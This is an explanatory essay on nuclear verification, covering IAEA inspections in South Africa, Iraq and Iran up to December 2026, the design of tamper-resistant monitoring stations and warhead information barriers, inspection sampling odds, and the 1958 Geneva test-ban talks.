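South Africa built six nuclear weapons and had begun a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in 1990, and the country had none left when it joined the NPT in July 1991. It told the IAEA how much highly enriched uranium it held but not what the uranium had been for. De Klerk revealed the weapons programme to parliament only in March 1993.

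The inspectors had to check an enrichment plant that had run for more than a decade without outside monitoring. Their first calculation of how much uranium-235 had passed through the plant did not match the declaration. South African officials gave them the plant's operating and accounting records, and let them interview former staff and visit sites the state had not declared. After reworking the figures, the inspectors found the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced. In September 1993 the agency reported that it had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete or that the weapons programme had continued. Inspectors also watched workers make the shafts unusable at a planned test site in the Kalahari desert.

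Governments accepted this account at all three levels, although there was considerable uncertainty in the uranium balance for such an old plant. The South African government had nothing to gain by hiding material, because it wanted to end the country's isolation. It also had no violation to confess, because it had built and dismantled the weapons before it joined the treaty. Neither condition held in Iraq or North Korea, so the South African case is weak evidence that thorough inspection can persuade rivals.

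### Iraq again, 2002–2003

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously sent inspectors back to Iraq, where none had worked since 1998. The IAEA looked for nuclear work, while a separate UN body looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA's inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, told the Council that they had found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

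The American case rested partly on two claims that the agency could check. The first was that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes for centrifuges. Inspectors traced the tubes to a short-range rocket programme and judged that Iraq would have had great difficulty using them to enrich uranium. The second was that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. When the United States handed over the documents behind this claim, agency staff quickly found that they were forged. One letter bore the signature of a minister who had left office more than ten years before its date.

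Vice President Dick Cheney said on 16 March 2003 that ElBaradei was wrong, and argued that the agency had underestimated Iraq before. That was true of the 1980s, but inspectors in 2003 could go where they liked, which they could not do before 1991. The invasion began on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led search team, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it.

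The IAEA was right about Iraq, but the United States, the most powerful member of its Board, acted on the opposite conclusion. US officials later accepted part of the agency's findings. In July 2003 the White House conceded that President Bush should not have said in his State of the Union address that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. France, Germany, Russia and China cited the inspectors' results when they opposed the war, though they also had other reasons.

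### Iran: from Natanz to the 2015 deal

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran then admitted to years of undeclared work, including the import of 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991. In November 2003 the secretariat reported these breaches, but said it had no evidence so far linking them to a weapons programme. Iranian officials welcomed that conclusion, while John Bolton, then a US under secretary of state, called it impossible to believe.

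The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, mainly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and did not want to derail the talks. Measurements had little to do with the delay. After Iran resumed work on its enrichment programme, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. Russia and China voted for the referral and for the four rounds of UN sanctions that followed between 2006 and 2010. Iran called the referral political and stopped applying the Additional Protocol, but it continued to let inspectors measure the uranium at its declared plants.

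The 2015 nuclear deal gave the agency more access than it had in any comparable state. Iran agreed to hold no more than 300 kg of uranium enriched to at most 3.67%. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow daily, cameras covered the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and instruments on the pipes measured enrichment continuously. The deal also set a 24-day limit for resolving disputes about access to suspicious sites. An eight-member commission could decide a dispute with five votes, so Iran, Russia and China, with one vote each, could not block an inspection.

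For more than two years, the IAEA reported that Iran was keeping within the nuclear deal's limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water. Iran, Russia, China and the European governments agreed. So did the Trump administration, which certified Iran's compliance to Congress in April and July 2017. In May 2018 the administration withdrew from the deal, objecting that the limits would expire and that they did not cover missiles. The agreement broke down even though states had accepted the agency's findings at all three levels.

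### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In February 2021 it again stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the agency could no longer track how many centrifuges Iran was making.

A second dispute concerned much older work. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel shared material from it with the agency. Inspectors later found uranium particles at several places that Iran had never declared. Iranian officials could not explain the particles and suggested that saboteurs had planted them, which went further than the usual objection to the agency's interpretation. On 31 May 2025 the secretariat reported that three of the places had been part of an undeclared programme that ran until the early 2000s.

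On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. Alvira notes reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution and used it as a justification for war.

Iran then suspended cooperation and accused the director general, Rafael Grossi, of partiality. In September 2025 he and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on steps towards renewed inspections. But late that month the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended came back into force, after Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause in the deal. In November the IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. The Board passed another critical resolution that month, and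 Iran declared the Cairo arrangement over.

A new war with Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026. Tariq Rauf, the former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan that both rounds of attacks came soon after an agency report. Observers may conclude that the report caused the attack, but Rauf thinks that conclusion is wrong.

Grossi and Iran also disagree about who is to blame for the loss of continuity of knowledge. Grossi attributed it to Iran's long refusal to give access, according to The Jerusalem Post. Iran's ambassador to the agency blamed the American and Israeli attacks in a November 2025 speech, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025). Each explanation fits part of the record. The agency lost track of centrifuge production in 2021 because Iran withdrew access, but it could still verify the highly enriched uranium until the strikes of June 2025.

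### An agreement about inspections that nobody could agree on

On 10 June 2026 the Board demanded that Iran give the IAEA access and account for its enriched uranium, but did not refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). About a week later the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on how they might end the war. They met in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June, and afterwards gave opposite accounts of what the memorandum meant for inspections.

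Defense One's *If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?* (2026) reported that US Vice President JD Vance said Iran had agreed to let inspectors return. Iran's spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei denied any new commitment and said cooperation would continue under the existing framework, according to *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. On 24 June Grossi said inspections would go ahead and that he was working out the details, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). By the end of November no inspector had visited the bombed sites.

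On 1 September the secretariat told the Board that Iran was still refusing to engage and that the secretariat could not verify the status of the affected facilities or their nuclear material. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger opposed the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), so the timing was poor for persuading Tehran. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions in the Council.

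Later that month the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi asked Iran for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By November Iran's position had hardened, and it told the agency it could not discuss inspections while the US president was publicly threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

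### Where things stood in December 2026

In the latest quarter, the agency's only inspections in Iran were at the undamaged Bushehr power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, far below weapons grade. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at the Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the bombed plants. In September, Najafi had told the Board that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". Inspectors could settle that disagreement by visiting the plants, if Iran let them.

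Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that Grossi has asked for "incremental steps". According to Rahman (2026), in *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*, Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections of attacked sites as long as it was unwilling to condemn the attacks. The agency would struggle to meet that condition. Iran also refuses to negotiate over its nuclear programme until the war has formally ended and the United States has accepted its terms on the naval blockade, reparations and frozen assets.

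Diplomacy had not stopped completely. Qatar said in early December that it was working with Pakistan and others to advance talks, but Araghchi hinted at the same time that Iran might change its nuclear doctrine (Ghanem, 2026, *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine*).

Western governments treat inspections as a legal duty that Iran owes in all circumstances, while Iran treats them as part of a bargain that its attackers have broken. The NPT and Iran's safeguards agreement support the Western reading, but Iran's security argument has some force. Inspectors who found the enriched uranium would have to report it to a Board that includes the United States, which has bombed Iran's nuclear sites and is threatening to do so again. Rahman reports that Tehran sees the pressure for inspections during a war as an attempt to gather intelligence for further attacks. A government that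 had moved the uranium to a secret plant would make the same argument, so the argument doesn't show whether Iran has done so.

Inspectors returning to Iran would have a harder job than in 2015. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association told reporters that Iran could have made more centrifuges than it installed at Natanz and Fordow, and might have put some at a site the agency does not know about. Matthew Sharp of MIT told Defense One that any gap between the uranium Iran presents now and the amount last verified would be hard to interpret, because some of it may lie under rubble. If Iran showed the inspectors 400 kg, they would have to decide whether the missing 40 kg was buried or hidden.

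### Does it help to separate the staff from the Board?

Alvira argues that the agency's credibility depends on keeping the secretariat's technical, impartial work separate from the Board's decisions, which can be political. On this view, Iran's attacks on Grossi and his staff damage the system that could clear Iran. The distinction matters more because no treaty defines non-compliance, and the Board judges each case separately, which lets it be flexible but also selective.

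The table lists votes in which the Board found a state in non-compliance or reported it to the Security Council. The votes show how much the verdict depends on politics. Syria's case concerned a building that Israel had bombed in 2007 and that the agency judged was very likely a secret reactor.

| Vote | State | For | Against | Abstained | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | North Korea | 28 | 2 | 4 | For | Against |
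| February 2003 | North Korea | 31 | 0 | 2 | Abstained | For |
| September 2005 | Iran | 22 | 1 | 12 | Abstained | Abstained |
| February 2006 | Iran | 27 | 3 | 5 | For | For |
| June 2011 | Syria | 17 | 6 | 11 | Against | Against |
| June 2025 | Iran | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against | Against |
| September 2026 | Iran | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against | Against |

Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006 and voted against doing so twenty years later. By then, their relations with Washington had worsened greatly, and the United States had left a deal that Iran was keeping. The cases also differed in that Iran had just restarted its enrichment work in 2006, whereas the finding of June 2025 was largely about activities more than twenty years old. The table cannot show how much each of these factors contributed to the change in their votes.

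Some evidence supports Alvira's view that the secretariat's work has a standing of its own. In November 2025 the delegation of the Russian Federation (2025) opposed a new resolution on the grounds that nothing in Grossi's report called for one. Najafi also quoted the report in Iran's defence. The following September, 36 European governments used the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) to praise the agency's work as independent and impartial. Both camps therefore appeal to the secretariat's work, but they read its reports selectively. Rauf told Gevorgyan that Western states focus on the areas where Iran does not cooperate, while Russia and China focus on those where it does.

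The accused state has less reason to respect the separation between the secretariat's report and the Board's verdict. The Board cannot reach a verdict without the report, and in June 2025 air strikes on Iran began within two weeks of it. To Iran, the report, the vote and the strikes can look like stages of one process. The United States also pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget. Iranian officials have also accused Grossi of passing sensitive information about their sites to the United States and Israel.

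Iran's charge of double standards has some basis in the Board's record, though less in the secretariat's. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly separated a little plutonium and enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The secretariat reported this to the Board, as it had reported Iran's breaches. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance and did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. In the Board's defence, the quantities were far too small for a bomb, and South Korea cooperated once the work came to light. But South Korea was also a close American ally, and the Board never had to say which of these reasons decided the matter.

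Iran erases the same distinction when Eslami demands a condemnation, because condemning an attack is a political act. The governments on the Board condemned Israel's bombing of Osirak in 1981 and could condemn these strikes too, but such a resolution would be much harder to pass because the United States is both a Board member and one of the attackers. If Grossi condemned the strikes on his own authority, he might get his inspectors into Fordow, but he would give Washington and its allies a reason to doubt whatever the inspectors reported from there.

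## How can both sides believe an instrument that stands on one side's soil?

An instrument's measurements don't depend on its makers' views of Iran or the United States, so using one could spare governments some of the quarrels over inspectors. But the instrument usually stands in the country it monitors. The host's technicians supply the power, guard the fence and make repairs, while the monitoring side may visit only occasionally. Engineers have worked since the 1970s to prevent tampering, and have had more success protecting the data leaving a station than the sensor that produces them.

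### An unattended station in a rival's country

From 1977 to 1980 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. American officials wanted seismometers inside the Soviet Union because seismic waves recorded within 2,000 kilometres of an explosion are stronger than those recorded farther away, as Chael explains in *Seismic verification studies at Sandia*. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, designed stations for this purpose. Its *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* reports that the laboratory put an unattended observatory, the National Seismic Station, into the field in less than 18 months.

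Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, published work in 1983 and 1988 on how anyone could believe such a station's data. He assumed that each side would cheat if it could, the host by forging data and the monitoring side by spying.

Simmons looked only at the data and left aside the physical protection of the sensor. This was a reasonable simplification for a seismometer in a deep borehole, which records the vibrations of anyone who digs near it, but it is less reasonable for a camera on a wall.

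### Why encryption fails the host

If the station encrypted everything it sent, the monitoring side would be fairly safe from forged data, since the host could hardly fake a convincing record without knowing the cipher. But the host could not read the data leaving its territory. It could not tell from them whether the box held a radio receiver as well as a seismometer, so its military would not allow the station near its bases.

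A compromise is to send the readings in plain form with a short check code. The station computes the code from the readings and a secret key that only the monitoring side and the sealed box have. The host can read the data, but if it changes them, the code will no longer match. The host might still worry that the code hides a secret message, so the monitoring side could hand over each key after using it, and the host could then recompute the old codes to check them.

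But the monitoring side also has the key, so it could invent a record of an explosion and give it a valid code. An accused government could claim this had happened, and no third country could tell who was lying.

A digital signature avoids this by using two linked keys. The private key stays inside the station, and anyone may have the public key. For each batch of readings, the station computes a digest, a short number that changes completely if a single reading changes, and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the readings, but nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. The readings are not encrypted, so the host can read everything. If each batch includes the time, the host can't pass off an old recording as a new one.

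The two sides still have to decide who controls the private key. The monitoring side could use it to fake a violation, and the host could use it to forge data that show no violation. Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a solution in which each party contributes its own means of authentication to the station and the system chains them together. Each party has to trust only the part it supplied. Nobody can forge a record undetected unless all the parties collude, and outsiders can verify that a record is genuine.

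After nearly two decades of work at Sandia, Simmons called this "a complete technical solution". That is fair for the data, but the method does not protect against a host that interferes with the sensor before the data are signed.

### A message hidden in the signature

Signatures can also carry hidden messages, a weakness Simmons found while studying a different scheme. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages would carry signatures that the Soviet side could check and the American side could not forge.

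Many signature methods allow a large number of valid signatures for the same message. A device can convey information by choosing among them according to a secret code. The host can confirm that the signature is valid and notice nothing wrong.

The earliest versions could hide only a couple of bits at a time. But ten bits can identify one silo among 1,000, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a device can spread them over several messages. By 1998 Simmons estimated that the most popular methods could potentially hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature.

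Cryptographers accept the mathematics, but some details of the story are uncertain. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) says that Simmons wrote his account 20 years after the discovery and based its illustrations on notes he no longer understood. A reader of the blog who knew about Cold War missiles doubted the background story. The post also says that the US National Security Agency assumed the method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice.

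Designers can reduce the risk by choosing a method that allows only one valid signature for each message, or by having the host contribute to any random numbers the device uses. The host still needs to examine the hardware to make sure the device works as promised.

### What the test-ban network does

When negotiators were finishing the test-ban treaty in 1996, its monitoring network might still have been built without digital signatures on its data. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), a Sandia paper, compared authenticating the data at different points in the network with not authenticating it, and recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. Another Sandia paper from 1996, *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats*, found no clear consensus on what security the network needed or which threats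 it should resist.

If stations authenticated their records with secret keys, any government able to check a record could also forge one, so each station would need a separate key for each member. Today's 321 stations and 187 members would need about 60,000 secret keys. With digital signatures, each station needs only one private key, and every member can check the station's records with the matching public key.

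Building this into stations took time. Herrington, Rembold and colleagues reported around 2000, in *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations*, that authentication had been "problematic", partly because station operators and manufacturers lacked detailed specifications from Vienna.

The system that emerged has several layers, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) sets out:

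- A security token at the station generates the keys, and the station attaches a signature to each batch of data.
- The International Data Centre and the national data centres check the signatures. The centre in Vienna does not use data with a failed signature to detect events.
- The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that reports when anyone opens it.
- The station also checks signatures on the commands it receives. Otherwise an outsider could, for example, start a calibration just when a real signal was about to arrive.
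- Analysts watch for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network.

This is weaker than Simmons's design in one important respect. In his scheme each side would add its own authentication, whereas in the test-ban network the host's own operator looks after the keys. In April 2026 the CTBTO trained such operators, whom member states nominate, to generate station keys and install the certificates that authenticate those keys, according to its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*. A valid signature therefore shows that nobody, including staff in Vienna, has altered the data since the station signed them. It gives much less assurance that the host did not feed the station a false signal.

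The comparison with other stations covers part of that gap. A host that replayed an old recording would have to add the waves from that day's earthquakes around the world, with the right arrival times and strengths. A host that turned down the sensor's sensitivity would make every distant earthquake look too small. Analysts would find it much harder to notice a host that erased only one faint local tremor, especially if no other station was close enough to record it.

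A hidden test would produce the same kind of tremor. In the Lop Nur dispute, the usable public recording came from Kazakhstan, so China could not have tampered with it on its own soil. If the same evidence had come only from a Chinese station, the American government would have had to consider whether the station had been tampered with. A station in a neighboring country may therefore build more trust than a more sensitive one inside the suspected country.

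### Who builds and runs the stations?

The CTBTO generally chooses a contractor through an international tender to design and install each station, then pays a local institution to run it, according to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. The host country's scientists know what is in the building and can read the same data that the CTBTO receives in Vienna. This arrangement answers most of the host's fears without special technology, but it also gives the host constant access to the station.

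The CTBTO certifies each station before accepting it. Herrington and colleagues describe how this worked for the American stations. The operator had to supply maps, circuit diagrams, software descriptions, lists of spare sensors and details of the staff's experience. Sandia compared the sensors with calibrated ones, searched the data for gaps, and rehearsed the official visit. Then a team from Vienna visited and ran its own tests, which could include cutting the power to see whether the station recovered, changing its keys remotely and checking the alarms. Some stations had to operate for at least three months before they could pass.

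The seismic array at Mina in Nevada, the state where the United States tested most of its nuclear weapons, was the first American station to go through Sandia's procedure. International staff examined a monitoring station on the soil of a nuclear power, with help from that country's weapons laboratory. The stakes were modest, because the instrument measures only ground motion and the operators had built it to be inspected. Certification also tests a station at one moment, and the host could change it in the years afterward.

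The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, forbids states to interfere with the verification system but lets them protect sensitive installations unrelated to it (CTBTO, 2023). All parties have an equal right to verify and an equal duty to accept verification. The host can therefore refuse to let a monitoring instrument reveal unrelated military secrets, but it can't treat the whole station as a secret.

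### Equipment that the IAEA shares with the host

A seismic record from Lanzhou reveals little, so China can let every signatory read it. A camera in a fuel plant may film commercial secrets, and other governments have no right to the pictures. Instruments that report to the IAEA remotely therefore need encryption as well as signatures. Coram, Hymel and colleagues, in *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, warn that inspectors may be less able to check a state's declarations if an adversary can alter messages, insert false ones or even view them. This encryption does not harm the host as long as the host can find out what the instrument records before the data are encrypted.

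At large plants, inspectors and the operator often share instruments, because a second set of gauges on every tank would cost money, take up space and interrupt production. Whichever side supplies an instrument, the other has to be able to check it.

To stop an operator from adjusting the readings of its own instrument, inspectors can study the design, test the instrument with their own radioactive sources, and copy the signal as close to the detector as possible, before it passes through the operator's computers. They can keep the electronics for that copy in a cabinet under their own seal. If the cabinet needs repair, a technician should open it only with an inspector present, and the inspectors then have to authenticate the equipment again. Otherwise, the host could stage a breakdown to replace the parts.

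Spare parts need the same care, because an operator could leave the installed unit alone and tamper with its replacement. The monitoring side can keep several identical units under seal, pick one at random for installation, and take another to a laboratory, where specialists take it apart and compare it with the agreed design. A unit returned from the laboratory should not go into the plant, because the host would not know what the specialists had added.

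Testers can also look for tampering without opening the instrument. *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects*, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes a method called differential fuzz testing for equipment kept in host countries. Testers give the instrument many varied inputs and compare its responses with those of a device they trust. If the two behave differently, somebody may have changed one of them. The method suits equipment that the monitoring side can visit but not remove. It could still miss a hidden circuit that reacts only to one trigger, because the testers would have to produce that trigger by chance.

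### A green light or a red one

With nuclear warheads, the measurement itself is the secret, because a detailed recording of the gamma rays and neutrons could give away the design.

A crude measurement is sometimes enough. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished them with a neutron detector. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, which produced different neutron patterns. The inspectors only needed to tell two known patterns apart, and the Soviet side could accept a detector that revealed so little.

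Proving that an object is a real warhead takes a more revealing measurement. An *information barrier* puts a computer between the detector and the inspectors. The detector records the full gamma-ray spectrum, and the computer checks it against criteria that the two sides have agreed, such as whether the object contains plutonium and whether that plutonium has the mix of isotopes used in weapons. The computer then deletes the spectrum and shows the inspectors only a green light if the object passed or a red light if it failed.

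Britain and Norway tried this out in a joint project that began in 2007. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians, who have no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear power dismantling a warhead, while British specialists played inspectors from a country without such weapons. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium, so no real secret was at risk. The two countries had developed the barrier together, which let each side question the other's choices before it was built.

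The lamp reassures the host more than it reassures the inspector. An inspector can check that the device shows green for a genuine sample and red for an empty container, but a dishonest host could have built it to pass those tests and still show green whenever somebody pressed a hidden switch. Inspectors therefore need to know more about the device when they are allowed to see less of the measurement.

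An instrument that shows only a yes-or-no light can still reveal too much if the inspector can take enough measurements. Suppose it tests whether an object holds more than a certain mass of plutonium, and the inspector may change that threshold between measurements. Each answer could halve the range of possible masses, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The two sides therefore have to agree on the thresholds beforehand and limit the number of measurements.

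In a later demonstration, Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States studied the opposite arrangement, in which the inspecting side supplies the equipment. A partner from outside the United States provided a monitoring device for use at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, and the American hosts had to certify it. Sandia, a US national laboratory, had designed the device, which must have made it easier for the hosts to accept than a Russian or Chinese one.

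Peter Marleau, a physicist at Sandia, has tried to avoid collecting the secret at all. His method, CONFIDANTE, uses a fast-neutron detector to measure two objects at once through a rotating screen. The pattern of openings on one side of the screen is the negative of the pattern on the other. If the objects are identical, their signals add up to a steady count that reveals nothing about either. If they differ, the count rises and falls as the screen turns. An inspector can watch the raw data, so nobody has to trust a computer to hide them.

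But the method only shows that two objects match. Somebody still has to establish that the reference object is a real warhead, perhaps by taking it at random from a missile on active duty. The steady count also protects the host only if the objects are identical and correctly placed, so an honest host could reveal more than it intended by placing a warhead badly.

### Why use a processor from the 1970s?

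The computer inside an information barrier is the hardest part to trust. A modern processor has billions of transistors, too many for a foreign inspector to check one by one, and a small group of them could be enough to produce a false green light. The device needs much less computing power than that, because it only has to count gamma rays in a set of energy bands and compare the totals.

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, two physicists who work on nuclear verification, therefore built a prototype around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, large enough to see under an optical microscope. Hobbyists have photographed the chip and reconstructed how it works. Both sides can buy used chips, open some of them and compare them with the published layout.

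The age of the chips matters as much as their simplicity. Whoever made a 6502 in the late 1970s or early 1980s could not have known that inspectors would use it on a warhead decades later. Even a government with great influence over chip makers would have had little reason to plant a suitable hidden switch, and no way to know which chips the inspectors would use.

The argument applies only to chips that really are old. A state with its own chip factory could make an altered copy and put an old label on it, so the two sides would still have to choose and open samples. They would also have to check the detector, the power supply and the circuit that turns the detector's signal into numbers, because not all of these are vintage parts. The approach doesn't transfer directly to tasks that need fast modern chips, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025)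 proposes devices for AI data centres that both sides would vet.

### How many units should inspectors take apart?

Taking a device apart destroys it, or at least makes it useless for the inspection, so the two sides can take apart only some of their devices. If the host does not know which ones the inspectors will choose, the sample also gives evidence about the devices left intact.

Suppose the host delivers 20 units and has altered two of them. The inspectors take five apart. The first unit they pick is clean with a probability of 18/20, the second with 17/19, and so on:

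chance of missing both = 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16 ≈ 0.55

The chance of catching at least one altered unit is therefore about 45%. If the inspectors then choose one of the remaining 15 units at random for the inspection, the host succeeds only if they missed both altered units and now pick one of the two. The probability of that is 0.55 × 2/15, or about 7%. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of altered units.

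| Units altered, out of 20 | Chance that five teardowns find at least one | Chance that the inspectors install an altered unit without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 45% | 7% |
| 3 | 60% | 8% |
| 5 | 81% | 6% |
| 10 | 98% | 1% |

The host can't raise its chance of success above 8%, because altering more units makes discovery more likely. Those odds are bad if discovery would wreck an agreement the host values, but they may be good enough for a host that is ready to leave the agreement anyway.

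The calculation assumes that specialists always recognise an altered unit when they open it. If they notice only half of the alterations, the chance of discovery with two altered units falls from 45% to about 24%. The calculation also assumes that the units to open are chosen fairly. One simple way to do this is for each side to write down a number in secret. They then reveal the numbers together, add them and use the remainder after dividing by 20 to select a unit. Neither side can steer the result without knowing the other's number.

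When there are many records to check, the formula is simpler. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspectors check *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. That chance is almost the same whether the archive holds 100,000 records or a million. But if only one record in 1,000 is false, 300 checks give inspectors a 26% chance of finding one, and they need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

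Random checks therefore work best against a host that has to cheat often, such as a plant operator who takes a little plutonium every week and falsifies the accounts each time. They are much less useful against a host that needs to hide only one event. A nuclear explosion is over in less than a second, and the host would have to falsify only a few minutes of one station's data. Computers can check the signature on every batch of data, which is one reason the test-ban network doesn't rely on sampling.

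### The host can still switch it off

Specialists at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed a device for warhead monitoring that lets the host control the release of data but not falsify them. In the design by Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014), a "Red Box" first verifies that the data came from authentic monitoring equipment and then signs them. The host reviews the signed data to make sure they reveal no secrets, then forwards them to the monitoring side. It can't change a number without invalidating the signature, but it can refuse to pass the data on.

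No signature, seal or old processor can stop the host from cutting off a station's data. The host controls the electricity, the communications link and road access, and can say that any of them has failed, as Russia's operators did when their stations stopped sending data in 2019. The network has to allow for genuine failures, because power cuts and storms are common at remote sites. Its technical standard for a primary seismic station calls for data at least 98% of the time, which allows about seven days of missing data a year.

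Designers can make it harder for a host to pass off a deliberate outage as a fault. A station can store its signed data and send them once the link is working again, so a real communications fault only delays the data. If they never arrive, the host has to give another explanation. A battery and a separate satellite link can rule out some explanations, and stations in neighbouring countries can cover part of the gap. The agreement can also limit how long an outage may last before the host has to let someone inspect the station.

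After February 2021, the IAEA's cameras at Iranian centrifuge workshops kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and offered to release them only if the United States lifted its sanctions. The sanctions stayed in place, and the agency did not receive the recordings. In June 2022, Iran had 27 of the agency's cameras removed.

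## Who sees the data, and who decides what they mean?

Even when a genuine recording reaches the other side, someone has to interpret it. American and Soviet scientists argued for three decades about how to read seismic signals, and began sharing recordings regularly only towards the end of that time. The test-ban network now gives its recordings to every signatory and leaves the conclusions to governments. The IAEA keeps most of its safeguards data confidential and draws its own conclusions.

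### Geneva, 1958

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to work out how to monitor a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he then agreed. On 1 July 1958, scientists from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries met in Geneva. They had seismic data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

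*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the delegations bargained over the size of the network. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events as small as one kiloton. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought could identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted a system based on his plan and declared that monitoring a test ban was technically feasible. According to a CIA account of the conference, the Western delegations kept the agenda technical, but politics influenced the discussions throughout.

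The delegates did not settle who should judge a doubtful signal. The Western side wanted an inspection whenever analysts could not identify an event, while the Soviet side wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member. Western scientists also distrusted stations run by the host country. At the time, the only agreed way to identify an explosion was to check that the ground first moved upwards at every station, and a technician could reverse that reading by switching a few wires.

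The agreement lasted only a few months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, and its seismologists concluded that small explosions were harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. Soviet and American scientists met again in late 1959 to discuss the new data, and disagreed along national lines, according to Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. They fitted different lines to the same explosions, where M is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

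- American: M = 3.65 + log₁₀ Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log₁₀ Y

The American line gives a magnitude of 3.65 for one kiloton, and the Soviet line gives 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this difference greatly affected how many earthquakes would have to be distinguished from explosions. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet scientists estimated 3,000.

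The Soviet scientists had left out readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, while the Americans had used every reading. Both choices were defensible, but each suited the government that had sent the scientists. A formula that seismologists later fitted to Nevada tests gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, almost exactly halfway between the two sides' figures.

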